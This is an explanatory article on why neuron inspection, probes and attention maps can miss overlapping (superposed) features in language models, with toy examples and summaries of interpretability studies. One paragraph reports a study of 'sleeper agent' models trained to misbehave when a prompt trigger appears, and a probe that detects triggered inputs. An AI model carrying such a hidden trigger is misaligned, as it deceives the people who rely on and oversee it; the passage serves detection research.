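# Why neuron probes and attention maps can miss overlapping representations in language models

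## What are overlapping representations, and what do probes and attention maps measure?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At every token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to establish what those numbers represent. Individual units in language models seem rarely to represent just one thing, such as French text or dates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored an explanation that much later work builds on. They proposed that a network can store more properties than it has units if the stored patterns overlap, which is called superposition. Where this occurs, a tool that inspects one unit, one weighted sum or one attention map may pick up a mixture of several things, and its output may not show this.

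### One layer of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. Along the stack, at every token position, runs a vector known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in. Its width runs from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Leaving aside a normalisation step, one layer turns the stream vector h into h″ in two additions:

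h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

The MLP block, also called the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream:

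MLP(h′) = W_out σ(W_in h′ + b_in) + b_out

The entries of σ(…) are the neurons. In the original transformer, σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these neurons have to pass information through the stream to just as many in the later layers. The neurons need not all carry different information, but the ratio is one reason to expect crowding in the stream.

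Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each on a small subspace of often 64 or 128 dimensions. For token t, a head computes a query vector q from the stream at t, and a key vector k and a value vector v from the stream at t and at each earlier token s. Then

A(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d_head)

output at t = W_O Σ_s A(t, s) v_s

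where d_head is the head's own width and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The grid of weights A is the attention pattern. The matrices that produce queries and keys determine it, and together they form the QK circuit. The matrices that produce the values and write out the result form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The two come apart cleanly. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the small attention-only models of their study, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and everything that remains to explain lies in the OV circuits.

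Since σ acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special directions, called a "privileged basis". The residual stream has no such basis, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix connected to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents, but a single coordinate of the stream is an arbitrary choice of axis.

### Features as directions

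A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Hebrew". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. The toy-model report by Elhage and colleagues weighs up three candidates and commits itself to none for good, whereas Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, ask that a feature both predict a concept and have a causal bearing on the model's behaviour. On the format there is more agreement. Much of the field works with the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has a direction in activation space and the activation vector is a sum of those directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

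h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f lists the values of d features, and W is an m × d matrix whose column w_i is the direction of feature i. In a well-known example from older work on word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". "Linear" refers only to how W combines the features. A feature's value can still be a highly nonlinear function of the tokens, as it is for whether a text is in Hebrew.

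The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every concept is represented as a direction, and the weak version holds that some are. Barez and colleagues treat the success of linear probes and of steering along single directions as evidence for the weak version. They also list enough counterexamples to make the strong version doubtful, such as days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles in some models. The argument about overlap depends only on the weak version being true of the features under study.

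Now suppose a layer has two neurons and three features to store. A plane has room for two perpendicular directions and no more, so some of the three must overlap. The most even arrangement puts them 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neuron 1's activation is then f_A − 0.5f_B − 0.5f_C, and neuron 2's is 0.87f_B − 0.87f_C, where 0.87 stands for √3/2. Unlike ReLU neurons, these toy neurons can have negative activations. The inner product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives a readout of that feature. The table shows these readouts for features that are either off (0) or on (1).

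| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries of −0.5 are interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the readout of another. In general, a readout along any direction v gives

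v · h = (v · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v · w_j) f_j

where the first term is the signal for feature i and the sum is cross-talk from all the others. With one feature on, a ReLU after the readout deletes the negative cross-talk and the answer is exact. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the same example and point out where it breaks: all three features on at equal strength give the zero vector, just as none do, and no decoder of any kind can separate two identical vectors.

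*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this layout to store colours, with A, B and C as red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane. If at most two of red, green and blue may be present, each point corresponds to only one mixture. In the row for A and B, the simple readout with a ReLU returns each feature at half its true value. A better decoder could recover the exact values, because no other mixture of at most two features produces (0.5, 0.87).

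### Why overlap can be worth its cost

Three directions in a plane overlap heavily, but overlaps can be slight in high dimensions because a space of m dimensions can hold far more than m almost perpendicular directions. By the Welch bound, among d unit directions in m dimensions, some pair has an inner product of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) in absolute value. This lower bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane and about 0.03 for ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions.

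Small overlaps still add up if many features are active together. Features can share dimensions with little interference if they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues tested this on toy networks small enough for every direction to be visible. They generated artificial inputs with n features, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the input x into m dimensions with h = Wx and reconstructed it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. A control network lacked the ReLU.

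With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the control kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how sparse the data was. The ReLU network did the same on dense data. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other shapes. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions.

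Features can share dimensions with little error if they are rarely active together. If 20 independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on fewer than 2% of inputs. On the rest, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias b also removes small positive interference. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features are stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder uses the sign of h to tell which feature is on, so it errs only when both are. If each is on with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing "off" for the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 when the features share the dimension and 0.01 when only one is stored.

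How sparse the features must be depends on whether the readout has to work for every pattern of active features or only for typical ones. For well-spread directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this kind of readout can identify which features are on, with high probability, when the expected number on is up to the order of m/log d. If the guarantee must cover every pattern, the number falls to the order of √m.

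These results come from artificial data with known features, and according to the toy-model report, it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The features in most of those experiments were independent, while words and topics in real text occur together, and this difference has since turned out to matter. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia text, representing 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed the same way as "December", so the presence of "December" raises the readout of "Christmas", which is usually correct. Interference between related features can thus help the network, and overlap need not be as small as possible. But this doesn't make it easier for an observer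 to tell the two words apart.

### What counts as superposition

The original description, more features than dimensions, leaves open what it takes for a feature to be stored at all. Any number of directions can be drawn in a plane. Prieto and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other in the set. And there must be a decoder that recovers every feature in the set from the activation vector to within a stated tolerance ε, in the sense that

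R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the recovered value) / (variance of the true value) ≥ 1 − ε

A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it within the tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. The two features in one dimension are in non-linear superposition, since the best linear decoder reaches an R² of at most one half for either. Whether a code passes this test depends on the data and the tolerance as well as the directions. That seems right, because the triangle works for inputs with one active feature but fails for inputs with three.

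The first condition also separates superposition from polysemanticity, and people often confuse the two. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. If two features lie exactly on the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45° moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so neither readout contains any interference. Rotating back restores one feature per neuron. Shi and colleagues use this case to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, whereas the inner products between directions do not change under rotation. Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because with more features than neurons, some neuron has to take part in several features.

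Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but they are weak evidence for superposition because they have other causes too. In their survey, Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. Barez and colleagues also allow that some concepts may have no name in any human language. A neuron that tracked one would presumably look polysemantic to a person.

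Sparse autoencoders provide further evidence for superposition in large models. These networks learn a long list of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. They have recovered millions of candidate features, many of them easier to interpret than neurons, and manipulating some of these features changes the model's output. But such methods can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, and a successful probe or steering experiment supports a linear direction without showing that it overlaps another. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Their conclusion is fair because, although the hypothesis has good support and no complete alternative, nobody has a list of a large model's true features to check the definition against.

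### What the common tools measure

The oldest way to interpret a neuron is to look at its top-activating examples. An analyst runs a large body of text through the model, records the neuron's activation at every token, and looks for a common theme in the passages with the highest values. These passages show what activates the neuron most strongly. In h = Wf, the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of all features whose directions have a component along the neuron's axis, and the top examples show only the largest values of that sum.

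To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then trains a classifier on labelled examples to predict it from activations. A linear probe computes v · h + b, with weights v on the whole layer's activations h; a sparse probe may use only a few neurons. The probe's accuracy on new examples measures how well a classifier of that type can predict the property from that layer, on that kind of data. A low score can mean that the information is missing or that the classifier is too simple to extract it. A high score can also mislead, because a flexible classifier may fit labels unrelated to the representation. As a control, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels and reporting the difference between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity.

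An attention map shows the pattern A of one head on one input, usually as a grid or as lines between words. It measures how the head divides its attention weight among the tokens available to it. The QK circuit computes this pattern, and the map doesn't include the value vectors or the output matrix applied to them.

### Present is not the same as used

These measurements are observations of a running model, and none of them alone shows whether or how the model uses what was observed. A property can be readable from a layer because an earlier layer used it and it remained in the residual stream, even if no later component uses it. It can also be readable because it correlates with something else. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The same caution applies to attention. The survey cites Jain and Wallace (2019), who found that attention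 weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

To show use, a researcher has to intervene. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the probe's direction w from the activation vector,

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

and measures what happens to the model's output. Activation patching copies the relevant component from a run in which the property holds into a run in which it does not, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. Neither test is clean. If the output stays the same after a removal, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If it changes, the removal may have damaged something besides its target, and overlap makes this likely. In the three-feature layout, deleting direction A turns B into (0, 0.87) and C into (0, −0.87), so that a readout along B's old direction returns 0.75 where it used to return 1.

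Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The first is that a decoder predicts the feature better than one that ignores the activations. The second is that the feature's value can be recovered to a stated accuracy, and the third is that the feature's direction has been identified. The top three levels concern the model's computation. The fourth is that a reconstruction of the activations can replace the originals without changing behaviour, the fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth is that the account predicts the results of new interventions. A probe by itself reaches the second level at most.

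MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agent" models, which had been trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. A single direction, computed from pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger, separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The direction is a very good detector for these models, but it does not identify the mechanism behind the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

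## Why can a feature go unseen when neurons are read one at a time?

A feature can be present without being visible in a single neuron's activation. Other features may cancel its contribution to that neuron, or the contribution may be too small to distinguish from everything else that affects the neuron.

### Cancellation and dilution

Take the three directions in a plane again and turn on B and C together:

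B + C = (−0.5 − 0.5, 0.87 − 0.87) = (−1, 0)

Neuron 2's activation is zero when features B and C are both on, just as it is when no feature is on. An analyst who tested neuron 2 on one feature at a time would correctly find that B raises its activation and C lowers it, but could not infer from a zero that B and C are absent. Neuron 1's activation is −1 when both are on, but if features can vary in strength, B alone at strength 2 produces the same value. The two activations together show which features are on, as long as at most two are.

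Dilution needs more neurons. Suppose a feature's direction has a component of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, so that turning the feature on raises each neuron's activation by 0.1. Everything else that happens in the layer adds noise to each neuron, with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the other neurons. In one neuron the ratio of signal to noise is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Adding up n neurons multiplies the signal by n but the noise only by √n:

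signal to noise = 0.1n / (0.3√n) = 0.33√n

For all 100 neurons together, the ratio is 3.3. The table shows what the ratio means for guessing whether the feature is on, assuming the feature is on half the time, the noise is normally distributed and the threshold is halfway between the two averages.

| Neurons added up | Signal to noise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 70% |
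| 25 | 1.67 | 80% |
| 50 | 2.36 | 88% |
| 100 | 3.33 | 95% |

Someone who tested the hundred neurons one by one would find that each detects the feature poorly, and might well conclude that the layer doesn't represent it.

The gain from pooling depends on the noise being independent across neurons. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of just 0.1, the ratio for all 100 would fall from 3.3 to about 1.0, because the shared part of the noise adds up as fast as the signal. In a real layer, much of the noise is interference from other features, which affects many neurons at once. A linear probe on the whole layer also pools neurons, so its gain depends on independent noise too.

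### What top-activating examples leave out

A diluted feature is even harder to find when an analyst reads only the top-activating examples, because most features are rare. Suppose the feature is active on one token in a thousand, and the analyst reads the 20 tokens out of a million that most activate one of its neurons. Under the same assumptions, a token with the feature is about four times as likely as any other token to make the top 20. But tokens without the feature outnumber those with it by 999 to 1, so the list contains 0.08 tokens with the feature on average, and for more than nine in ten of these neurons it contains none.

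In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. One latent was active mainly on Hebrew text. The most similar neuron had a correlation of only 0.1 with it, and the researchers found no characters from the main Hebrew Unicode block in any neuron's top examples.

One latent tracks Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. A negative coefficient means the latent lowers the neuron's activation, so Arabic script is unlikely to appear in that neuron's top-activating examples. A search of the top 20 examples for every neuron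 found only one example in Arabic script, from a neuron whose other examples were 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The neuron that correlated best with the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and it was also the best match for the Hebrew latent.

To check that the autoencoder hadn't just picked up a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also repeated the procedure on a second model that differed only in its random starting weights, and found latents that correlated with the originals at 0.91 for Arabic and 0.92 for Hebrew. So the features look real, and inspecting single neurons would have missed them. The researchers picked these cases because the characters make them easy to verify, so the examples show that features can be missed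 this way, but not how many are.

Top examples can also suggest a clear pattern that turns out to be wrong. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed 624,712 sentences from four collections to BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They then sorted the sentences by how strongly they activated individual units in the last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. In those from novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who saw only one of these collections would have been fairly confident about what unit 221 does.

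The researchers then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 randomly chosen units, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives a mostly geometric explanation. The four collections of sentences occupy regions of BERT's activation space that are separate enough for a linear classifier to tell which collection a sentence came from. The top ten sentences along any direction therefore come from a different region for each collection. Sentences near each other in this space also tend to be similar, so ten neighbours will usually have something in common whatever the direction represents. Annotators also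 contribute, as one of the six found patterns at almost three times the rate of another.

Some units did have a somewhat stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. The rates expected by chance are 1.7% in a single collection and almost zero in all four. So BERT does have directions with a consistent meaning, but the top ten sentences are a bad way to find them.

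People often use this study as evidence about neurons, but its "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that leaves BERT's last layer. They belong to the residual stream, where the axes have no special status. Random directions produced patterns just as often as these coordinates did, in 82% of cases. The experiment tests the practice of naming a direction after its top examples, and the results would probably look similar in a model without any superposition.

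### Probes that select neurons

Researchers can also start from a property and search for the neurons that predict it. By 2021, they commonly did this by training a probe on a whole vector of activations, using it to rank the neurons by importance, and then testing the same probe on only the k highest-ranked neurons. They took high accuracy with a small k as evidence that the model stores the property in those few neurons.

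*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two problems with using a probe's accuracy to judge a ranking of neurons. First, the accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the ranking. Second, information can be present in the neurons without the model using it.

One study compared three ways to rank neurons. The first uses their weights in a linear classifier. The second uses a Gaussian classifier, which fits a normal distribution to each neuron's values, and repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most. The third, introduced in the study, uses no probe and ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between labels. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, the study tested each ranking forwards and backwards, plus a random one, with both classifiers. The tests covered 13 grammatical attributes,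 such as number and tense, in nine languages and three layers of the multilingual models M-BERT and XLM-R, for a total of 156 combinations per model. Each neuron was one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output.

Fewer than half of the combinations followed the order expected if accuracy reflected the quality of the ranking, with a good ranking always beating a random one and a random one beating a reversed one. In the rest, one of the two classifiers did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better, partly because it memorised which words carry which label, as its lower selectivity showed. In other cases it modelled the data badly and the linear classifier did better. When Antverg and Belinkov kept the classifier fixed, the rankings mostly followed the expected order, so they do contain information.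 But a claim such as "these ten neurons encode tense" may depend heavily on the choice of probe. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

For the second problem, the researchers changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions for the attribute. The ranking made without a probe was best at finding neurons the model uses, although it had not excelled in the accuracy tests. The neurons that encode an attribute overlapped with, but were not identical to, those the model uses for it.

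Two years later, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach more carefully to MLP neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, and found the clearest example of dilution in a language model of useful size. They studied seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 yes-or-no features in ten groups, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For each feature and layer, they trained linear probes that could use at most k neurons, and reduced k in steps from 256 to 1. At each step they kept the neurons with the largest weights and retrained the probe. For small k they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set, which removes one source of doubt about whether ranking by weight picks the right neurons. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections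 that are correct with the share of cases detected.

If a probe using one neuron does about as well as one using 256, the feature has something like its own neuron, but if the score keeps rising with k, the information is spread across neurons. Both patterns occurred. French text, Go code and US patents each had a neuron that was active almost exclusively in that context. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, removing one neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%. Reading neurons one at a time therefore finds some features, and evidence from 2026 suggests that neurons can form as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders.

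Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" but not to either word without the other. For each of the 21 compounds they tried, they found many neurons that separated the cases almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so an analyst with only that list would have labeled it as a neuron for a German word fragment.

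The model can still distinguish "social security" from other text by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer each respond to the phrase, but each responds at least as strongly to some other inputs. Those inputs differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations is higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else in the text. Word pairs suit this scheme because only one pair can end at any given token, so no two are ever active together. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

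The number of neurons a feature needs also varies with model size. On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models. This drop was visible for programming languages and facts about people, while parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number in models of all sizes. Some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, seemed to need fewer neurons in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model has room for separate neurons for the different reasons to write in capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, and so has no single neuron for capitals in general.

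A probe's score can be hard to interpret when it rises as the probe reads more neurons. If one neuron predicts "athlete" poorly and ten predict it well, the feature may be spread over neurons that each do many other things. But the model may instead have one clean neuron for each of ten sports, which would make "athlete" the union of ten features. We can distinguish these cases by looking at the activations, because in the second case each athlete activates only one of the neurons. A property such as "living female football player" is harder to diagnose, since a model can combine separate neurons for living, female and football. One neuron would then predict the property poorly and three would predict it well, even without superposition.

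A high score for a single neuron can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Looking beyond a neuron's strongest activations is a partial remedy. To compare neurons with latents, Bricken and colleagues divided the range of activations into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. An annotator who didn't know whether a unit was a neuron or a latent then scored how well one explanation fitted the examples. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis.

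Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, drop the requirement that one explanation should fit. Earlier automated methods asked a language model to describe what a neuron's top examples have in common, which presupposes that they have something in common. PRISM works in three steps:

1. It collects 1,000 excerpts of web text, spread over the top 1% of the neuron's activations.
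2. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups.
3. A language model reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each group and writes a description, so that each neuron gets five.

A neuron whose five descriptions are similar probably has one meaning, while one whose descriptions differ is polysemantic. Seven human annotators rated eight units on the same scale and mostly agreed with the automatic score.

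To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compared the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They measured how well the activations separate the two groups with AUROC, where chance is again 0.5. The table shows results for neurons in two models and for sparse autoencoder latents in two others.

| Units described | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Best method with one description |
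|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first column, but that comparison favours PRISM because it gets five attempts and the other methods get one. With only ten test texts per description, the scores are so noisy that the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61 if the texts were independent and ties rare. The GPT-2 XL result is far above that and the Llama result is moderately above it, so for many neurons at least one of the five descriptions does fit. On average, the five descriptions score about as well as a single description from an older method in GPT-2 XL and somewhat worse in Llama. A user who doesn't know which of the five to trust therefore gains less than the first column suggests.

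The use of five groups per neuron is also a choice. Kopf and colleagues found that more groups improve the best description but lower the average, and they acknowledge that a fixed number cannot guarantee that all of a neuron's main concepts appear. The preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) adds, citing the BERT study, that the descriptions depend on the text collection and may miss rare patterns. Sampling the top 1% is much broader than reading the top 20, but a feature that adds 0.1 to each of 100 neurons would still be unlikely to fill one of the five groups in any of them. PRISM makes an analyst less likely to mistake a neuron that responds to several concepts for one that responds to a single concept, but it does little to reveal features that no single neuron expresses strongly.

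### Shared words and shared meanings

Reading neurons one at a time can make a model look more entangled than it is, as well as simpler. Suppose a neuron is active on "bank" both in a sentence about loans and in one about a river. Standard measures count two unrelated concepts and classify the neuron as polysemantic, although it may only be responding to the word itself.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much this matters. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two clearly different senses, from text in which people had marked the sense of each word. They built sentence pairs covering all four combinations of same or different target word and same or different meaning. For each pair, they compared the activations of MLP neurons at the target words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

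In all nine, pairs with the same word in different senses had more similar activations than pairs of different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the first kind of pair and 0.076 for the second. To compare layers and models, they divide this gap by the full range:

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

where S is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. An R above zero means that the shared word contributes more than the shared meaning. In GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and the larger models show a similar decline.

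Ait Hou and Hwa also computed R for the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. For GPT-2, the result is 0.71. In every next-token predictor where they made the comparison, R is higher in the first MLP layer than in these vectors, and they conclude that the models don't merely inherit the effect from the input. In GPT-2, though, the first layer's R is only slightly higher, and every later layer's is below 0.71. The same numbers could simply mean that the word itself dominates at first and the model determines its meaning layer by layer. Ait Hou and Hwa largely accept this, granting that neurons active for every sense of a word probably represent the word before the model has determined its meaning. They claim only that such neurons should not count as evidence of superposition.

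The meaning of a word was much harder to find in single neurons. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 differed strongly between the two senses of a word. A probe on those neurons identified the sense with 91% accuracy, compared with 69% for a random group and 42% for neurons insensitive to the sense. Part of that gap comes from how the groups were chosen, but a second test also suggests that the selective neurons carry information about the sense. When Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of the neurons selective for one sense with their averages, the model got worse mainly on sentences with that sense. Replacing the activations of the insensitive neurons had little effect on sentences with either sense.

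Some of the polysemanticity in earlier studies may have come from shared words. In Ait Hou and Hwa's data, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. That figure applies only to words with several senses, and they warn against treating it as a general rate. When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect in GPT-2, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons counted as polysemantic no longer qualified, while roughly nine in ten still did. They consider this reduction a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 neurons most tied to each word.

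## When does a linear probe on the whole layer fail too?

A linear probe on a whole layer combines the activations of all its neurons, which is often enough to find a feature that no single neuron shows. But the probe computes only one weighted sum of those activations, and a layer can hold a feature that no weighted sum recovers.

### Writing a feature and reading it back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Under linear representation, the model adds features into the activation vector linearly, as in h = Wf. Under linear accessibility, a weighted sum also gets them back: for every feature i there is a probe vector v_i with

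|v_i · h − f_i| < ε

on every input under study, where ε is the tolerated error. Researchers have often treated the two claims as one. In the toy-model report, for example, Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" to the neurons of the next layer.

Overlap alone does not prevent linear access. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". The probe vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the "happy" direction, so it recovers "cat" exactly whether or not "happy" is on. Likewise, the probe vector (0, 1.25) recovers "happy" exactly whether or not "cat" is on.

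A probe vector therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but it need not point along its own feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all feature directions are almost parallel and each probe vector is almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction, yet every readout is accurate. If the probe vectors and feature vectors all have length close to 1, each probe vector must point roughly along its own feature's direction. But a trained probe need not have that length, so even an accurate probe's weights may be a poor guide to the direction in which the model writes the feature.

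With more features than dimensions, no set of probe vectors can cancel all the interference. Linear access can survive even then if the features are correlated in the right way. In the three-feature layout from the earlier sections, the readout of A is

f_A − (f_B + f_C)/2

Suppose the features are the shares of a text written in each of three languages, so they always add up to 1. Then f_B + f_C equals 1 − f_A, the readout equals 1.5f_A − 0.5, and a probe that adds 0.5 and divides by 1.5 returns the exact share. Prieto and colleagues show that this works whenever the feature values vary in no more independent ways than the layer has dimensions. They add in a footnote that the interference lines up less well with the signal if new data has different correlations. If a text is half language A and half computer code, the three shares add up to only 0.5, and the same probe returns 0.67 instead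 of the true share, 0.5.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest code without linear access stores two independent features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, so each has a variance of p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add up, which makes the variance of h equal to 2p(1 − p). The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p), because f₂ contributes nothing to it. The slope of the best linear prediction is the covariance divided by the variance of h, which is one half:

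f̂₁ = p + h/2

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The probability p cancels, so making the features rarer doesn't help. When feature 2 turns on, the prediction for feature 1 falls by a half, although feature 1 has not changed. A smaller weight on h would reduce this error but also the response to feature 1.

The readout ReLU(h) is wrong about feature 1 only when both features are on, so its expected squared error is p²:

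R² = 1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The ReLU readout scores 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. It does worse than the linear readout when p is above one third, so its advantage depends entirely on sparsity. Shi and colleagues conclude that a feature can be present in the layer even when a linear probe scores low.

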